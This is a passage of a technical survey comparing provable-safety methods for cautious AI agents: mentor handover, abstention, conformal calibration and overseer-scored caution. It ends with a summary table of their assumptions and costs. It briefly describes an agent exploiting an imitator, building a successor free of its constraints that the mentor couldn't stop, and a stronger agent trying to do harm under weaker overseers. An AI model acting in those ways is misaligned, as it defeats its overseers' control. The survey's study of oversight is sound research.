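After a long run of good rewards, the agent has little to gain from trying anything new and a lot to lose, hence the name. If it assigns probability q to receiving a reward of −L forever, its expected value is at most 1 − (L + 1)q. With L at 999, a q of 0.2% is enough for the agent to hand control to a mentor.

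New situations produce this kind of doubt because the mixture covers all computable environments, with more weight on shorter programs. For any event E that hasn't happened yet, the mixture includes an environment that behaves normally until E and then gives −L forever, which no data from before E can rule out. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues used similar programs to show that an agent can exploit an imitator, but here such programs make the agent cautious.

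The safety theorem says that if

L ≥ 2^(K(E) + C)

then the agent never brings about E before a mentor does. K(E) is the length of the shortest program that recognises E, and C is an unspecified constant.

The capability theorem says that the agent learns to do about as well as its best mentor, or better. The number of steps on which it falls noticeably short grows only slightly faster than T^(2/3) over T steps. A supporting result limits how often caution hands control to a mentor:

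expected number of cautious handovers ≤ L/(1 − γ) × ln(1/w)

where γ is the discount factor and w is the prior weight on the true environment.

Under the two theorems, a larger L protects against events that take more bits to recognise, but it also raises the limit on handovers. Suppose γ is 0.99 and w is 2^(−1,000). With L at 999, the limit is 69 million handovers, but the protection covers only events that a program of about ten bits could recognise, even if C is zero. An event that takes 100 bits to recognise needs an L of at least 10³⁰, which raises the limit to about 9 × 10³⁴.

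The random handovers also require a lot of the mentors' time. With the schedule in the capability theorem and γ at 0.99, mentors are in charge for about 70% of steps around the millionth step, 26% around the billionth and 4% around the trillionth.

The theorems hold even if the mentors are inconsistent, tired or impossible to predict, as long as they are safe. They have to be safe even when they take over partway through something the agent began, which is the difficulty Kosoy's critic raised with the half-built reactor. They don't have to recognise every catastrophe, as long as they know a safe action.

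Realizability now applies to the environment, which has to be in the mixture. It includes everyone the agent deals with except the mentor, so the problem of people who model the agent can return. So can the problem that a description of a human is long. Ebtekar and Cohen show that if the mentors are short programs, the agent never takes an action that no mentor would take. A person isn't a short program, and by this argument L would have to be exponential in the length of the person's description.

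The paper lists several other limits. The agent isn't computable. It can't tell good novelty from bad, so it may never achieve anything its mentor can't. It might also build a successor that lacks its constraints and that the mentor couldn't stop.

Suwandi asks whether a trained predictor would hand over control at the same moments as the ideal one. In a simplified version with runs of fixed length, it does if

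distance of the ideal value from the threshold > (L + 1) × b + planning error

where b limits how far the two predictors' probabilities for a whole run can differ. Suppose L is 999, the threshold is −1, the ideal value is 0.9 and planning is perfect. Then b has to be below 0.0019. If deployment reaches some situations 100 times as often as training did, the training error η must be below about a ten-millionth of a bit per run to guarantee this. After a history that occurred in one training run in 1,000, it would have to be 1,000 times smaller still.

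Handing over control exactly when the ideal agent does doesn't ensure that a trained agent is safe. In an example from Suwandi, two environments are equally likely, and the action that succeeds in one fails in the other. The ideal agent breaks the tie in favour of the first action. A trained agent whose predictor slightly overrates the second action chooses that one instead. Neither agent hands over control, but in one of the environments the ideal agent always succeeds and the trained agent always fails.

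### Abstaining without a mentor

An agent with no mentor may still have the option of doing nothing. In *Learning When Not to Learn* (Liaw and Plaut, 2026), the agent can either abstain, which always earns 0, or commit to a policy it already has, which earns at most 1 but can lose any amount. Situations are points in space, and the policy is known to be beneficial at one familiar point, the origin. The proof assumes that situations are drawn independently from one distribution and that the reward for committing changes by at most L per unit of distance. This second condition serves the same purpose as local generalization in proofs with a mentor.

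At distance d from the origin, committing therefore loses less than L × d. The algorithm commits only within a radius that grows with the length of the run, and it stops committing in any region where the results so far show that committing does harm. Liaw and Plaut prove that average regret goes to zero for any fixed distribution of situations.

They also prove that some caution is necessary but can't always succeed. If situations can be so extreme that their average distance from the origin is infinite, an agent that always commits on its first step can have infinite expected regret. But caution can also fail. For example, if all 1,000 situations in a run are 1,000 units away and L is 1, committing might gain 1 every time or lose 999 every time. Committing once to find out could lose 999, and never committing could forgo a total of 1,000, so no algorithm does well in both cases.

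This approach removes the supervisor's policy from the proof, but someone still has to build the original policy and report the rewards. Abstaining also has to be safe, which it may not be for an agent halfway through moving a database. If the description of a file doesn't say whether it has a backup, two files with identical descriptions can carry very different risks, and the assumed limit on how fast rewards change doesn't hold. The amount of data needed also grows exponentially with the number of dimensions.

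### Calibrating against observed errors

*Conformal prediction* puts a reliable margin of error around any model's predictions, even if the model is wrong, though a worse model gets a wider margin. Suppose a model predicts the risk score that a supervisor will give each deletion, and the designer records its errors on 99 past cases. If the past cases and the next one are *exchangeable*, meaning that every order of the 100 is equally likely, the next error is equally likely to have any rank among the 100. So with at least 95% probability, it is no larger than the 95th smallest of the recorded errors.

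Exchangeability is an assumption about how the data arise, and it replaces the assumption that the supervisor belongs to the hypothesis class. It fails if the supervisor tires, learns the job or starts to see different requests because of what the AI does.

Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, avoid that assumption by adjusting an agent's caution after every outcome. Several overseers, such as smaller AI models, score each possible action. The penalty for an action is the total difference between its scores and those of a safe fallback, such as leaving the file. The agent chooses the action with the highest value of

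usefulness − λ × penalty

and then updates λ:

new λ = λ + η × (loss − α)

Here the loss is between 0 and 1, α is the average loss the designer will accept, and η is now the size of the adjustment. Bad outcomes make the agent more cautious, and good ones make it slightly less cautious.

The guarantee follows from adding up the updates. Over T decisions, the average loss equals α plus the total change in λ divided by ηT. If the agent never does harm when λ is above some level, λ can't rise much past that level, so the second term shrinks towards zero as T grows. Suppose deleting a file is worth 1 more than leaving it, and a harmful deletion always changes the overseers' total score by at least 0.2. Then the agent makes no harmful deletions while λ is 5 or more. With α at 1%, η at 0.1 and λ starting at 0, it makes at most 151 harmful deletions in 10,000 decisions, whatever order the requests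 come in.

In tests on software engineering tasks, weaker overseers held back a stronger agent that was trying to do harm. In text-based games, the method reduced ethical violations while the agent kept earning rewards. Overman and Bayati report that the rate of bad outcomes was close to the chosen target in both settings.

The method depends on someone noticing the harm. If reviewers miss 30% of harmful deletions, a recorded rate of 1% means a true rate of about 1.4%. If they never notice one kind of harm, the method doesn't limit it. If every overseer scores a harmful deletion the same as leaving the file, no value of λ will prevent the deletion. The agent also becomes more cautious only after harm has occurred, and 151 deletions are too many if each one destroys the only copy of something important.

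### The repairs compared

When errors are frequent, reversible and quickly noticed, adjusting caution after each outcome requires the least knowledge of the supervisor. Abstention is better when harm is irreversible, provided that doing nothing is safe and the agent's inputs record what makes a case dangerous. Credal sets are most useful when tests have established a minimum standard for the supervisor. The Golden Handcuffs agent requires the least predictability from a mentor, but nobody can run it yet.

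| Repair | Assumption removed | Assumption added | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agnostic guarantee | The person's policy is in the class | Some policy in the class is close enough, and examples are independent draws | More data, and the best-in-class error remains |
| All computable policies | The person fits a small class | The person is computable and has enough prior weight | The exact learner isn't computable, and approximations can be very wrong about improbable people |
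| Reflective oracle | The person doesn't reason about the AI as the AI reasons about them | Everyone's policy is computable with the same oracle | The oracle isn't computable |
| Credal sets | One exact policy describes the person | The person always stays within one of the sets | The agent forgoes reward when the person does better than the worst case, and the general algorithms are slow |
| Golden Handcuffs | The mentor's policy is in the class | The environment is in the class and the mentors are safe | The agent isn't computable, needs a lot of mentor time and avoids useful novelty |
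| Abstention | A mentor is available | Doing nothing is safe, similar situations carry similar rewards, and situations are independent draws | Forgone benefits, and data needs that grow exponentially with dimension |
| Conformal prediction | The model of the person is correct | Past and future cases are exchangeable | Margins may be wide, and they hold only on average |
| Caution adjusted after each outcome | Cases are exchangeable | People see the harm, and enough caution prevents it | Harm comes before the correction, and only the average is limited |
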